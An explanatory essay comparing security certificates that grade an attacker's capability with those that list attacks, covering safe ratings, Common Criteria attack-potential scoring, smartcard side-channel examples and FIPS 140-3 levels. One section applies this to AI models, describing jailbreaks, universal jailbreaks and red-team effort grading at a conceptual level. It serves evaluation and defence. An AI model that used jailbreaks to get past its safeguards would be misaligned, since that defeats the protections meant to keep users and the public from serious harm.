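# Certifying AI safety by attacker capability or by a list of attacks

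## Two ways to say what a certificate guarantees

A security certificate is a statement by someone other than the manufacturer that a product resists attack to a stated degree. Burglary tests for safes go back nearly a century, and tests for chips and software go back several decades. Developers of AI models now face the same question of what a certificate should guarantee. Whoever writes the standard can either describe the attacker that a product must withstand or list the attacks.

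The rating on a burglary safe describes an attacker. An American safe may carry the label TL-30, where TL stands for "tool" and 30 is the net working time in minutes. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, according to the dealer Safe and Vault Store. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* explains that the safe fails if testers open the door or make a six-square-inch hole through it. ULSE, part of the American testing organisation UL, sets out other classes in its *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011). These add cutting torches and explosives, extend the attack from the door to the body, and lengthen the time to as much as an hour. UL grades gun safes in a similar way. The lowest level in UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* gives one technician five minutes with common hand tools, and the next gives two technicians ten minutes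 with carbide drills. At the top level, the technicians use the most advanced tools, and a hole of just over two square inches fails the safe.

A lock's certificate could instead list only the attacks the lock withstood, such as picking, drilling and impressioning (working out a key from marks the lock leaves on a blank). UL's standard for key locks comes close to this, with eight named attacks. According to Lockwiki's *UL 437*, a door lock has to survive ten minutes each of picking and impressioning, and five minutes each of forcing, drilling, sawing, prying, pulling and punching. A buyer learns nothing from this about other attacks, such as bumping, which opens common locks with a specially cut key. In *High Security Lock Standards and Forced Entry*, Tobias (2007) described an eleven-year-old girl who bumped open a popular American household lock in five seconds, and warned that bumping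 also defeats some locks sold as high-security.

### Who takes part, and what they sign

Most schemes have four main parties. A developer makes the product and applies for the certificate. An evaluator (a laboratory or team) attacks the product to assess it. A certification body reviews the evaluator's report and issues the certificate, and a buyer relies on it. Often someone else, such as an insurer, relies on it too. According to Chubbsafes' *Test Procedures*, insurers cover the contents of a safe at the correct value only if the safe has the appropriate grade.

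The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets formal rules for who may test and certify IT products. It creates a European scheme based on the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of such products. Developers may not assess themselves. Testing and certification bodies operate independently of each other, and national authorities supervise both. A product certificate should last at most five years.

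None of these parties certifies that a product is "secure" without qualification. Under the Common Criteria, the evaluator works from a document called the security target, which lists the threats, the assumptions about where the product will operate, and the requirements it has to meet. A certified product may still contain several residual vulnerabilities, which the certificate does not cover. Common Criteria (2022) defines these as weaknesses that attackers cannot exploit in the expected environment but that a stronger attacker than anticipated could.

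### The two claims, stated exactly

Let *P* be the product and *L* a fixed list of attacks. The list claim is:

*for every attack a in L, a fails against P.*

For the grade claim, let *S* be the set of all attacks that would succeed against *P*, including those that nobody has thought of yet, and let cost(*a*) be what attack *a* demands of the person who carries it out. The grade claim is:

*the minimum of cost(a), over all a in S, is at least c.*

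In words, the cheapest attack that works costs *c* or more. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) calls this minimum the "cost to break" and defines it as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability. This definition combines two costs that certifiers often separate. Identification is working out an attack for the first time, and exploitation is repeating it on another copy once the method is known.

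The effort an attack requires can be measured in units other than money. For safes, the measure is minutes of work with a given set of tools, while Common Criteria evaluators add up several factors into a score called attack potential. An attacker grade is a level on such a scale, defined by the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker is assumed to have.

Neither claim implies the other. A lock can pass every test in *L* and still open in seconds under an attack that isn't in *L*. A TL-30 safe can meet its rating but fail against explosives, which belong to a different class of test.

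### What testing can establish

Suppose evaluators drill through a safe door in 25 minutes. Their attack belongs to *S*, so the minimum time needed to break through, taken over all attacks in *S*, is at most 25 minutes. Later successes can lower this limit but cannot raise it.

Suppose instead that they try sawing, prying and picking for an hour each, and all three fail. They have learned that these three attempts are not in *S*. But the minimum is taken over attacks that work, so they can't infer from failed attempts how long the fastest working attack takes. A method they haven't tried might still work in two minutes. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) makes this point about safe ratings, which are "clearly not lower bounds" because tools or techniques unknown at the time of the test might cut the required time substantially.

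Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that people can see that a system is insecure when it fails, but that no period without failures shows it is secure, since nobody may have found the flaw yet. A test can therefore refute a grade claim but never confirm one. A list claim is easier to verify, because an evaluator can check whether a product meets a fixed set of goals. Herley notes that problems arise when someone treats those goals as the whole of security and an attacker "steps outside" them.

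Schechter proposed another way to get a lower limit on the cost to break a system. The developer offers a standing reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another for less than the reward would presumably have come forward, so the cost to break should be at least that amount. This inference holds only if capable people have heard of the offer, judge their own chances correctly, and prefer the reward to whatever they could do with a secret attack. A criminal gang or an intelligence service may well prefer to keep the attack secret.

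Mathematical proof, the other route, also starts from assumptions about the attacker. Researchers proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, lets information flow through its storage channels only as its security policy permits. The survey *SoK* (2024) recounts that Spectre, a processor leak discovered five years later, violated this property. The proof covered only attackers who stayed within its model of the machine.

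That leaves expert judgment, which is worth more than the logic alone might suggest. People who test safes make generous assumptions in the attacker's favour. They work regularly, study the construction drawings and get several tries, so they usually need a fraction of a real burglar's time, according to ESSA's *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), a white paper from a European industry association. Blaze mentions American government containers rated at zero minutes against forced attack that may take an hour or longer to open in the field. This margin offers some protection against small improvements in technique, but none against a different kind of method. Blaze treats the ratings as informal guidelines, useful mainly for comparing one safe with another.

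### Static and adaptive attacks

The list claim is easy to verify when each entry is a fixed procedure, because a tester can run everything on the list and record the results. For example, the European standard for security glass has a machine strike the pane with an axe, 30 times for one class and 50 for the next. ESSA says that laboratories can usually reproduce each other's results from machine tests. But it also points out that a lock cylinder's passing the automated drilling test does not mean that nobody can drill the lock. Unlike a machine, a skilled burglar reacts to the product.

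Security researchers would call the machine's attack static, because someone fixed it in advance, and the burglar's adaptive, because the burglar adjusts it to how the target responds. As a list entry, "thirty blows from this axe" is one attack, whereas "drilling" covers indefinitely many, some of which the tester will not have thought of. A promise to resist drilling for five minutes is therefore a small grade claim inside a list. UL's key-lock standard consists of eight such promises, so it has the problems of both designs: a ninth kind of attack may be missing from the list, and the stated times are not proven minimums. Tobias reported that some locks with high-security ratings fail within a few minutes, often well under the ten that UL sets for covert entry.

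### Feature checklists and mixed schemes

A standard can also prescribe how to build the product, without referring to attacks. German safe standards worked this way from the 1960s to the 1980s, with rules for features such as wall construction. ESSA calls this the design concept. It needs no test laboratory, any manufacturer can follow it, and two inspectors will rarely disagree about a wall's thickness. But a burglar who had learned to open one product could open the others in a similar way. The rules could specify walls precisely but not doors, so one standard was repeatedly revised to remove flaws and eventually withdrawn. Manufacturers also had little reason to invent anything better.

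A checklist requirement can even measure the wrong thing. According to Blaze, UL required the most common class of commercial safe lock to have at least 1,000,000 different combinations. But the permitted looseness of the dial left as few as 40 distinguishable positions for each of the three numbers, or 64,000 combinations, and limits on the last number reduced that to 51,200. Users who also followed a typical manufacturer's advice on choosing a "good" combination had 22,330 left, less than 2.5 percent of the nominal figure. Schechter saw a related problem in software, where vendors copied each other's security features until everyone had them. The vendors spent time on poorly tested additions when they could have been fixing weaknesses.

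Real schemes combine the two designs. The checklist for a TL-15 safe requires a combination lock from an approved class, and either a weight of at least 750 pounds or instructions for anchoring the safe. The safe also has to resist a defined set of tools for a defined time. A safe can meet both kinds of requirement and still have a weakness that the minutes on its label don't reflect. UL considers the most common approved locks secure only against non-experts, and Blaze found that a practised person can usually work out the combination of one in 30 to 60 minutes, leaving little or no trace.

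The industry has moved toward grading the attacker. ESSA went through more than 50 burglary standards, old and current, and marked 24 as relying at least partly on prescribed construction and 28 on what it calls the risk concept. In the risk concept, evaluators give each tool one value for the effort of carrying and using it and another for risk, then calculate a score from these values and the time the attack takes. Countries that wrote completely new standards in the last 40 years usually chose this approach. ESSA thinks it is the closest to reality, but concedes that the values are subjective, that buyers need the result explained, and that someone has to recheck the numbers every few years.

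### Three meanings of "attacks improve"

The need to recheck arises because attacks improve, a phrase that covers three separate changes.

When someone finds a new attack, the known part of *S* grows, but *S* itself already contained the attack. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2025) reports two researchers' warning about two different vulnerabilities in many of Securam's electronic safe locks. Securam planned to update its locks but not to patch any it had already sold. Two decades earlier, Blaze had written that it was "not at all clear" how to measure the security of electronic locks.

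A known attack may become easier to carry out. Trying every combination of a safe lock by hand is hopeless, but by 2004 a commercial robotic dialler could open most three-number locks overnight or over a weekend. The idea was as old as the combination lock, and the only change was that cost(*a*) had fallen. Better drills also lower cost(*a*), and DIN's *Secure storage units* (2019), the German version of the European safe standard, includes an extensively updated set of attack tools.

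More people may also become able to carry out an attack that requires the same resources as before. Locksmiths long guarded the technique of finding a combination from the feel of the dial, and one textbook of the 1950s advised readers to destroy it after learning its contents. Blaze judged the skill not especially difficult to master, and noted that a novice may need hardly more time on a given lock than an expert. As more people learn the technique, the attack still takes 30 to 60 minutes, but more people can carry it out. This case overlaps a little with the previous one, because a good textbook also reduces the resources an attack requires if time spent learning is counted among them, and whoever writes a standard has to decide whether to count it.

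### The same claims about AI models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They could help a user do serious harm, for instance with a weapon or a computer intrusion, so developers add safeguards. They train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. All three certificate designs can be applied to these safeguards. A developer can test a fixed collection of known jailbreaks and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve their goal. It can have skilled people attack the model and report how much effort they needed, or it can simply document that the filters and monitoring are in place. Models differ from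 safes in how easily an attack can be repeated. Blaze observed that few weaknesses in physical security allow a cheap, low-risk attack that others can easily replicate, as weaknesses in computers often do. An expert may need weeks to find a jailbreak that a stranger can then paste in seconds, unless account monitoring catches the copy. Anyone who grades a model's safeguards by effort therefore has to specify whether the grade measures the effort of finding a jailbreak or of reusing one.

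## How Common Criteria scores the attacker

To calculate attack potential, Common Criteria evaluators score each working attack on five factors and add up the points. A product reaches a grade only if every working attack they found scores high enough.

The general instructions are in an annex to Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the manual that evaluators follow. Smartcard evaluators use different points and bands, so 25 points on one scale are not equivalent to 25 on the other.

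### The five factors

Elapsed time runs from the first search for a weakness to the finished attack. Expertise means general skill. A layman has none, a proficient person knows how products of this type behave, and an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and hardware, and how to devise new attacks. Evaluators use the "multiple experts" level only when separate steps of the attack need expert skill in quite different fields, such as cryptography and the physical manipulation of chips.

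Knowledge of the product means what the attacker knows about its particular design. Information is public if anyone can find it on the internet, restricted if the developer shares it under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive if only certain teams inside the company have it, and critical if only a few individuals do.

Window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack requires. Access is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred, and difficult beyond that. Equipment is standard if an attacker can readily buy or download it, specialised if getting it takes some effort, and bespoke if someone has to build it specially, if suppliers restrict its sale, or if it is very expensive.

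| Factor | Points on the general scale |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0; a week 1; a fortnight 2; a month 4; two to six months 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 respectively; longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
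| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Evaluators may choose values in between. For an attack that needs twenty copies, they can give anything from one to four points. They can also rule an attack out because the window is too short, for example if the attack takes two weeks and the owner changes the key every week.

Common Criteria describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but motivation adds no points to the score. The total measures how hard an attack is, not how likely anyone is to try it. A determined attacker may well hire experts or buy better tools, and the people who write a product's security requirements have to allow for that when they choose a grade.

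### From points to levels

The developer chooses one of five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. (AVA stands for vulnerability assessment and VAN for vulnerability analysis.) The product has to withstand a Basic attacker at the two lowest levels, an Enhanced-Basic attacker at the third, a Moderate attacker at the fourth and a High attacker at the fifth.

| Points for a working attack | Attacker it requires | Levels the product can still meet |
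|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | all five |

An attack worth 21 points requires a High attacker, so a product that falls to it resists only Moderate attackers and fails if the developer claimed AVA_VAN.5. Evaluators check every successful attack this way, and one below the threshold is enough to fail the product, no matter how many harder attacks it withstood.

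The manual's worked example is a login system that locks a terminal for an hour after six wrong pass numbers. Users choose four to six digits, with no repeats and no runs such as 3456. If a user picks only four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 after excluding the 14 runs. The count of wrong guesses resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make 60 guesses an hour without triggering the lock. Finding the right number takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. A layman with standard equipment and no inside knowledge can do this within days, so the attack scores 1 and the system fails at every level.

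The level also determines how thoroughly the evaluators search for weaknesses. At AVA_VAN.1 they search public sources for known ones. At AVA_VAN.2 they add some unstructured analysis, which distinguishes the two levels even though both assume the same attacker. At AVA_VAN.3 they follow up anything that concerns them in the developer's documents. At the top two levels they go through all the design evidence according to a plan, though they can still miss an attack that is easier than the ones they find.

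Buyers learn little about attacks above the tested grade. *Scheme Note 22* (2020), from Sweden's certification body, CSEC, requires evaluators to report remaining weaknesses only if exploiting them would take an attacker one band above that grade. CSEC reasons that evaluators will typically not have recognised weaknesses that are harder to exploit.

### A separate scale for smartcards

A thief can take a stolen bank card to a laboratory and attack the chip at leisure. Early slides by CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, explained that smartcards needed their own table because attack techniques were evolving extremely quickly, powerful attacks were not necessarily costly, and the industry wanted different laboratories to reach comparable results.

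ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published the current European version, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices*, in 2025. It differs from the general method mainly in that evaluators score identification and exploitation separately and then add the two scores. Identification ends with a script, a step-by-step description of the attack. Evaluators assume that someone else then uses the script to carry out the exploitation. ENISA calls this a worst case, since rival criminal gangs might not share their scripts.

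| Factor | Points on the smartcard scale (identification / exploitation) |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public information 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; a still more closely guarded class, "critical+", 9/not practical |
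| Access, in number of cards | under 10 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | none 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; multiple bespoke 7/8 |
| Special test samples | not required 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

The number of cards replaces the window of opportunity. Equipment is classed mainly by purchase price. Equipment costing up to €10,000 counts as standard, up to €200,000 as specialised, and anything above that as bespoke. A slow exploitation earns more points than an equally slow identification, presumably because a criminal has to repeat the exploitation for every card.

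A card gets no rating if any known attack on it scores below 16. A lowest score of 16 to 20 means the card resists Basic attackers, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. These names describe the attacker the card withstands, whereas the bands of the general scale describe the attacker who succeeds. A card therefore needs 31 points for AVA_VAN.5, while a product on the general scale needs 25.

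### One attack through every factor

Suppose evaluators extract a payment card's secret key by statistically analysing measurements of its power consumption. They need three weeks to devise the attack and two days to repeat it on another card.

Identification took three weeks, which is less than a month, so elapsed time scores 3. Exploitation took two days, which is less than a week and scores 4. Devising the attack takes an expert (5), but a proficient person can follow the script (2). The evaluators relied on critical design documents to identify the attack (6). The script contains everything needed to repeat it, so knowledge scores 0 for exploitation. Each phase uses fewer than ten cards (0 and 0). The measuring equipment is specialised (3 and 4), and the evaluators needed no special samples (0).

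Identification scores 3 + 5 + 6 + 0 + 3 + 0 = 17 and exploitation scores 4 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 10, for a total of 27. The card resists Moderate attackers, which is enough for AVA_VAN.4 but four points short of AVA_VAN.5. Thiebeauld (2015) presented a similar rating that came to 26, because repeating the attack took less than a day and so scored 3.

Small changes in the assumptions can change the rating. If an attacker needed only restricted documents, the total would drop to 23, one band lower, so the chip's rating depends partly on the developer's document security. If the extracted key were a master key shared by all cards, the script would already contain it. ENISA allows no points for exploitation in that case, so the total would be 17, which is Basic. A countermeasure that destroyed 10 to 29 cards in each phase would add three points, bringing the total to 30, one short of the top level.

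The verdict would be different under the general table, where the same attack scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 11 for critical knowledge, 4 for equipment and 0 for access if the attacker can buy as many cards as needed. The total is 25, enough for AVA_VAN.5.

### Estimating effort that nobody spent

A criminal may work on a card for years, but according to ENISA, an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking it, and testing a new chip from scratch at AVA_VAN.5 should take about three person-months. Many of the points are therefore given for work that no one has done.

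Evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase without carrying it out in full, and they may also stop partway through identification. For example, if an experiment reveals part of a key, they calculate how long it would take to find the rest by trying every remaining possibility. They can use the row for more than four months only by extrapolating in this way, and they must support the estimate with measurements of how the time grows, not with intuition or a lucky success.

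The developer can speed up the evaluation by lending the evaluators special samples. Some let the evaluators switch off countermeasures, and others contain a secret they already know, so they can check at once whether an attack has found it. A real attacker would have to steal such a sample or do without. The evaluators therefore calculate two totals, one for an attacker without the sample and one for the work they did plus points for obtaining the sample. They normally use the lower total. Suppose a sample with a known key had cut identification in the example from three weeks to four days, and the developer guards such samples as sensitive. Elapsed time would drop by one point and the sample would add five, for a total of 31. The estimated total without the sample is 27, so the rating stays at 27.

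Evaluators justify each value in their report, and the developer can challenge it before certification. If the developer challenges a well-founded extrapolation, the evaluators must run additional tests. They must inform the certification body, and these tests must not replace other attacks they had planned. If the evaluators and the developer cannot agree, the certification body decides.

The developer has an interest in arguing that attacks are hard. In the example, if the developer persuaded the others that devising the attack takes experts in two fields and that repeating it takes one expert, the total would rise from 27 to 31, and the card would pass AVA_VAN.5 with no change to the chip. This is why it matters that the certification body has the final say.

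### Attack lists inside the scheme

A certificate based on an attacker grade still relies on attack lists. The general manual describes five categories of generic vulnerability for evaluators to consider, including bypassing a security function and tampering with it. The smartcard document has a more specific catalogue, with classes such as physically modifying the chip, disabling its sensors, disturbing it so that it makes errors, reading secrets from its power use or radiation, misusing its test functions, weakening its random numbers, and breaking the separation between applications.

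Evaluators have to consider at least these attacks, though they need not carry out every one. They select the relevant ones together with the certification body and also look for others. If a laboratory finds a working attack that isn't in the catalogue, it scores that attack like any other, and the card can fail because of it.

JHAS, the hardware-attacks subgroup of the Joint Interpretation Library, provides much of the material. According to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*, its members come from certification bodies, laboratories, and developers and users of the products. The published catalogue contains only outlines, and laboratories ask the certification bodies for detailed descriptions and sample ratings. GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure chips and devices, keeps its own catalogue. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue,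 2026) explains that each member may send at most two people, who must have suitable expertise and sign a non-disclosure agreement. This secrecy keeps attack instructions away from attackers, but it also prevents buyers from checking how complete the catalogues are.

Updating a list takes time once it has legal force. The Joint Interpretation Library published the parent text, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), in February 2024. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group endorsed the EU version in March 2025, and the Commission adopted it in December 2025, 22 months after the parent text was published, with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025). Certifications already under way may continue with the earlier version. Eurosmart (2024), which represents the industry, had complained that the update process was cumbersome and kept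 the annexes from reflecting the state of the art. This delay probably did little harm, because the new version mainly clarified some rules on access to information and added a reference.

Software evaluators have no generally recognised catalogue. When a Polish laboratory assessed software that authorises electronic signatures, it had to invent its own tests and show that they were demanding enough for AVA_VAN.5. *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity* (Andrukiewicz and Krawiec, 2025) describes one test that tried to get fake signing requests accepted. The test scored 29 points on a French variant of the general table: 7 for taking more than a month, 8 for multiple experts, 11 for critical knowledge (reading the source code), 1 for easy access and 2 for specialised software. The score is evidence that the laboratory can mount a very demanding attack, but not evidence of whether a less demanding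 one would work.

### When invention stops earning points

The first laboratory to use a new kind of attack may spend months developing it and building the equipment. The next laboratory can reuse most of that work on a different card. If evaluators kept awarding points for that original work, the second card would look harder to break than it is.

The smartcard rules therefore set a cut-off date, which the certification body determines and the European scheme then harmonises. Evaluators count the time and expertise that went into creating an attack until that date. After that, they still count the work of adapting the attack to the card they are evaluating, but not the effort of inventing it.

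Suppose more than two of the three weeks in the example went into inventing the statistical method, and a few days into adapting it to this card. After the cut-off, the identification score for elapsed time drops from 3 to 2. If a proficient person can now do the adaptation, the score for expertise drops from 5 to 2. The total falls from 27 to 23, and the card, which had qualified for AVA_VAN.4, now reaches only AVA_VAN.3.

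Cheaper equipment can also lower an attack's score. ENISA expects to revise its tables as computing power grows and tools become cheaper or easier to obtain. A machine changes from bespoke to specialised when its price falls from just above €200,000 to just below, and an attack that uses the machine in both phases then scores four points lower.

This is an advantage of scoring effort, because the same scale can show that a known attack has become easier. But it works only if the certification body picks the right date. If it waits too long, cards keep getting credit for an obstacle that no longer exists, and if it acts too early, developers are penalised for attacks that few people can yet perform. The rule also doesn't change certificates already issued until someone carries out a re-rating.

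### Do different people reach the same score?

Common Criteria states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the type of product. The adjustments can be large. A third European scale, in ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), covers products such as payment terminals. On it, an expert adds 2 points for identification and 3 for exploitation, compared with 5 and 4 on the smartcard scale. Evaluators count a day as eight hours of labour and divide a machine's unattended running time by three. These differences needn't cause problems as long as everyone assessing the same type of product uses the same table.

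The sharpest criticism comes from the car industry. Its security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, offers a version of the general table as one way to rate how feasible an attack is. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer, Loderhose and colleagues, 2022) draws on a parts supplier's early experience with the standard. According to the summary of its findings in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), the scoring gave inconsistent results that often did not reflect reality, and analysts differed widely in how they understood "window of opportunity".

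Breier and Hou then showed that one attack on one component can receive all four of the car standard's feasibility ratings, depending on the attacker's knowledge and access. The attack uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb the check a car's control unit makes when it starts up or installs an update. They calculated 27 points for the first person to develop it, which means very low feasibility. Someone following a published method scores 11 with a spare unit on the bench (high feasibility), 15 with the access of a repair workshop (medium), and 21 as a thief who has to remove the unit and put it back unnoticed (low).

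Part of the problem is that the car industry's table is coarser. It gives 4 points for an attack that takes up to a month and 17 for one that takes up to six months, so five weeks of work scores 17, compared with 7 in the general Common Criteria table. The analysts also have to assume how long an attack would take, often before anyone has tried it. Common Criteria evaluators have at least attacked the product, and they must defend their figures to the developer and the certification body.

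Most of the spread also disappears once analysts agree on which attacker they are rating. Breier and Hou propose to score the follower unless there is evidence that each unit requires fresh work, and to assume the widest access that any relevant attacker has. A component would get no credit for resisting attack until there is test evidence. These rules would make the example rating definite and more cautious. Breier and Hou have not yet measured whether independent analysts agree when they apply them.

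### What a single total conceals

Two attacks with the same total can require different kinds of attacker. On the general scale, an attack gets 11 points for needing critical knowledge and 10 for needing three months of work. An outsider may find these obstacles about equally serious, but an employee who already has the knowledge faces only the second. Common Criteria notes that the factors are not independent, since expertise or better equipment can often replace time. Breier and Hou cite Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort.

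Another drawback of the smartcard rating is that it depends on the sum of the identification and exploitation points. ENISA separates the two because the people who manage the risk need to know how much effort an attack takes once a script is on the internet. In the worked example, 17 of the 27 points are for work that has to be done only once. The "Moderate" rating doesn't show that a criminal faces only the remaining 10 after the attack is published.

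Evaluators record the points for each factor, so anyone with access to their report can see the detail. Whoever writes the requirements can also specify each factor separately, for instance by describing the attacker as an expert with specialised equipment. Breier and Hou suggest comparing attacks factor by factor. If one attack needs no more of any factor than another and does at least as much damage, it is the easier one, whatever its point total. This avoids arbitrary exchange rates between time and money, but it can't rank two attacks when one needs more time and the other needs more equipment. A certificate needs a pass mark, which is hard to set without some way of trading one factor against another.

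The method also has difficulty with chains of vulnerabilities. O'Donoghue discusses an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor that combined four vulnerabilities, each worth 6 to 8 points for identification. Adding these would give 24 to 32, but smartcard evaluators score the complete path once, so that they don't count the same expert and tools four times. With up to four months' work, one expert and standard equipment, the identification phase comes to about 11, only slightly more than a single vulnerability would score. O'Donoghue says that the method doesn't really consider attacks in several parts, and that people apply it to products it wasn't intended for. For example, the number of samples matters when an attack destroys chips, but hardly at all when the attack comes over a network. GlobalPlatform's experts are working on levels for software that depend more on familiarity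 with the target and the depth of analysis, and they list agentic AI as a new topic under the time factor.

### Public knowledge

Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, argued that evaluators lag behind attackers. Under the methodology of the time, evaluators at the two lowest levels were not expected to know specific conference papers or detailed university theses. Attackers can read anything that has been published and, if the product is on open sale, study as many copies as they like. Laboratories have limited time and money, and Ruiz Gualda described the real world as "two steps in front" of them. He thought laboratories did better with products used in restricted environments, where outsiders struggle to get access or information.

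The objection is strongest at the low levels, where the evaluators' search is also shallowest. At the high levels for smartcards, the expert groups and the cut-off rule address much of it, since a technique that has become common knowledge no longer earns points for its invention. ENISA also tells laboratories to distinguish procedures developed in-house from those available outside, and to rate the attack by the effort an outsider would need. A laboratory with an unpublished tool may break a card in a day and still have to award points for the weeks an outsider would take.

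CSEC also tells evaluators to search the public vulnerability databases again if more than 30 days have passed between their assessment and the final report. This search finds weaknesses already reported for the product or its components, but it may miss a paper describing a new technique that nobody has yet tried on them. In Breier and Hou's car example, publishing such a technique lowers the score for elapsed time from 17 to 1.

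## How FIPS 140 levels work

FIPS 140-3 is the American federal standard for cryptographic modules, the pieces of hardware or software that encrypt data and hold the keys. A module can be a chip, a plug-in card or a software library. The standard has four levels, and each higher level suits a more exposed device. Laboratories mostly test the levels as lists of required features, although the levels sound like attacker grades. Unlike Common Criteria evaluators, the laboratories don't score the effort of an attack.

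NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) counts data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected, so American agencies have to buy validated ones. NIST, the American standards institute, runs the programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. A vendor has an independent, accredited laboratory test its module, and the two bodies review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate. Before the programme began in 1995, each government office had to assess encryption products itself, with no common requirements.

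FIPS 140-3 contains few requirements of its own. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, it takes its requirements from the 2012 edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and its tests from the 2017 edition of another, ISO/IEC 24759. New editions of both came out in February 2025, but NIST still listed the older ones that November. Replacing the previous American standard, FIPS 140-2, which dates from 2001, was also slow. NIST circulated a draft replacement in 2007 and a revised draft, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, in 2009. Cooper and Schaffer (2019) published the final version under the same title a decade later. NIST can interpret existing requirements much faster. Its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists four rounds of changes to its guidance in 2026, the latest of which added a section on environmental testing in November.

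### What each level adds

ISO/IEC 19790 divides its requirements into 11 areas, such as physical security, authentication and self-tests, with up to four levels in each. The cryptographic techniques are the same at every level, according to ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), so a Level 4 module doesn't encrypt data any better than a Level 1 module. But it should protect its keys better if someone gets hold of the module.

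Schaffer's *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (2020) requires modules at every level to offer at least one service that uses an approved algorithm or security function. Under the older FIPS 140-2, as summarized by the module vendor Utimaco (2021), operators authenticate by role or individually at Level 2. At Level 3, if a module takes in or gives out a key in separate parts, operators must authenticate individually for each part. FIPS 140-3 largely keeps the steps in physical protection that Utimaco lists. One difference is that it deals with abnormal voltage and temperature starting at Level 3, whereas FIPS 140-2 did so only at Level 4.

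| Level | Physical protection | Other additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | An approved algorithm or security function, as at every level |
| 2 | Locks, or seals and coatings that show tampering | Authentication of operators, by role or individually |
| 3 | Detection and response when someone opens a cover or door; either built-in protection against abnormal voltage and temperature or a test of how the module behaves under them | Individual authentication for each part of a split key; side-channel requirements |
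| 4 | An envelope around the module that detects tampering and responds; built-in protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Stricter side-channel requirements |

ISO/IEC calls the FIPS 140 levels "qualitative", and none of them comes with a figure for the attacker's time, skill or budget. A buyer of a Level 3 module knows that opening the cover triggers a response, but not whether an expert would need an hour or a month to reach the keys some other way. The levels do suggest different kinds of attacker. Level 2 suggests someone who doesn't want to be found out, Level 3 someone who opens the case to get at the keys, and Level 4 someone who drills in from any side or chills the module until it malfunctions. NIST encourages this reading by describing settings that range from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location.

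### From a requirement to a laboratory test

Tamper response usually means that the module erases its keys before an attacker can read them. ISO/IEC 24759 breaks each requirement of this kind into three parts. The first is an assertion, a sentence copied from ISO/IEC 19790 that must be true of the module. The second lists the evidence the vendor must supply, and the third sets out what the tester must do.

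Schaffer gives NIST's version of the erasure requirement. At all four levels, the module must provide methods to erase all unprotected keys and other secrets. The vendor documents how the erasure works, which secrets it covers, why it leaves any others in place, and why an attacker would not have time to intervene. The tester checks these documents, establishes which secrets the module holds and gives the erase command. The tester then tries to perform cryptographic operations with each erased secret to confirm that none is accessible. The tester also checks that the erasure was fast enough and that any secrets left behind are encrypted or sit inside another validated module. The tester cannot just answer "yes" in the report and must describe the method, tools and results.

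Two laboratories should agree on most of these steps, because they can check whether an erased key still works. But trying to use the key would miss a trace in memory that only special equipment could read, so assurance on that point rests on the vendor's explanation. The speed requirement is vaguer. Erasure must happen "in a time that is not sufficient to compromise" the secrets, and that time depends on the attacker, whom the requirement doesn't describe.

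Abnormal temperatures can make a chip malfunction in ways that expose its secrets. If the vendor of a Level 3 module chooses testing over built-in protection, the tester cools the module from its normal range until it shuts down or erases its secrets, and then heats it in the same way. The module also passes if it keeps working normally. The test does not cover errors that an attacker causes by other means, such as an electromagnetic pulse.

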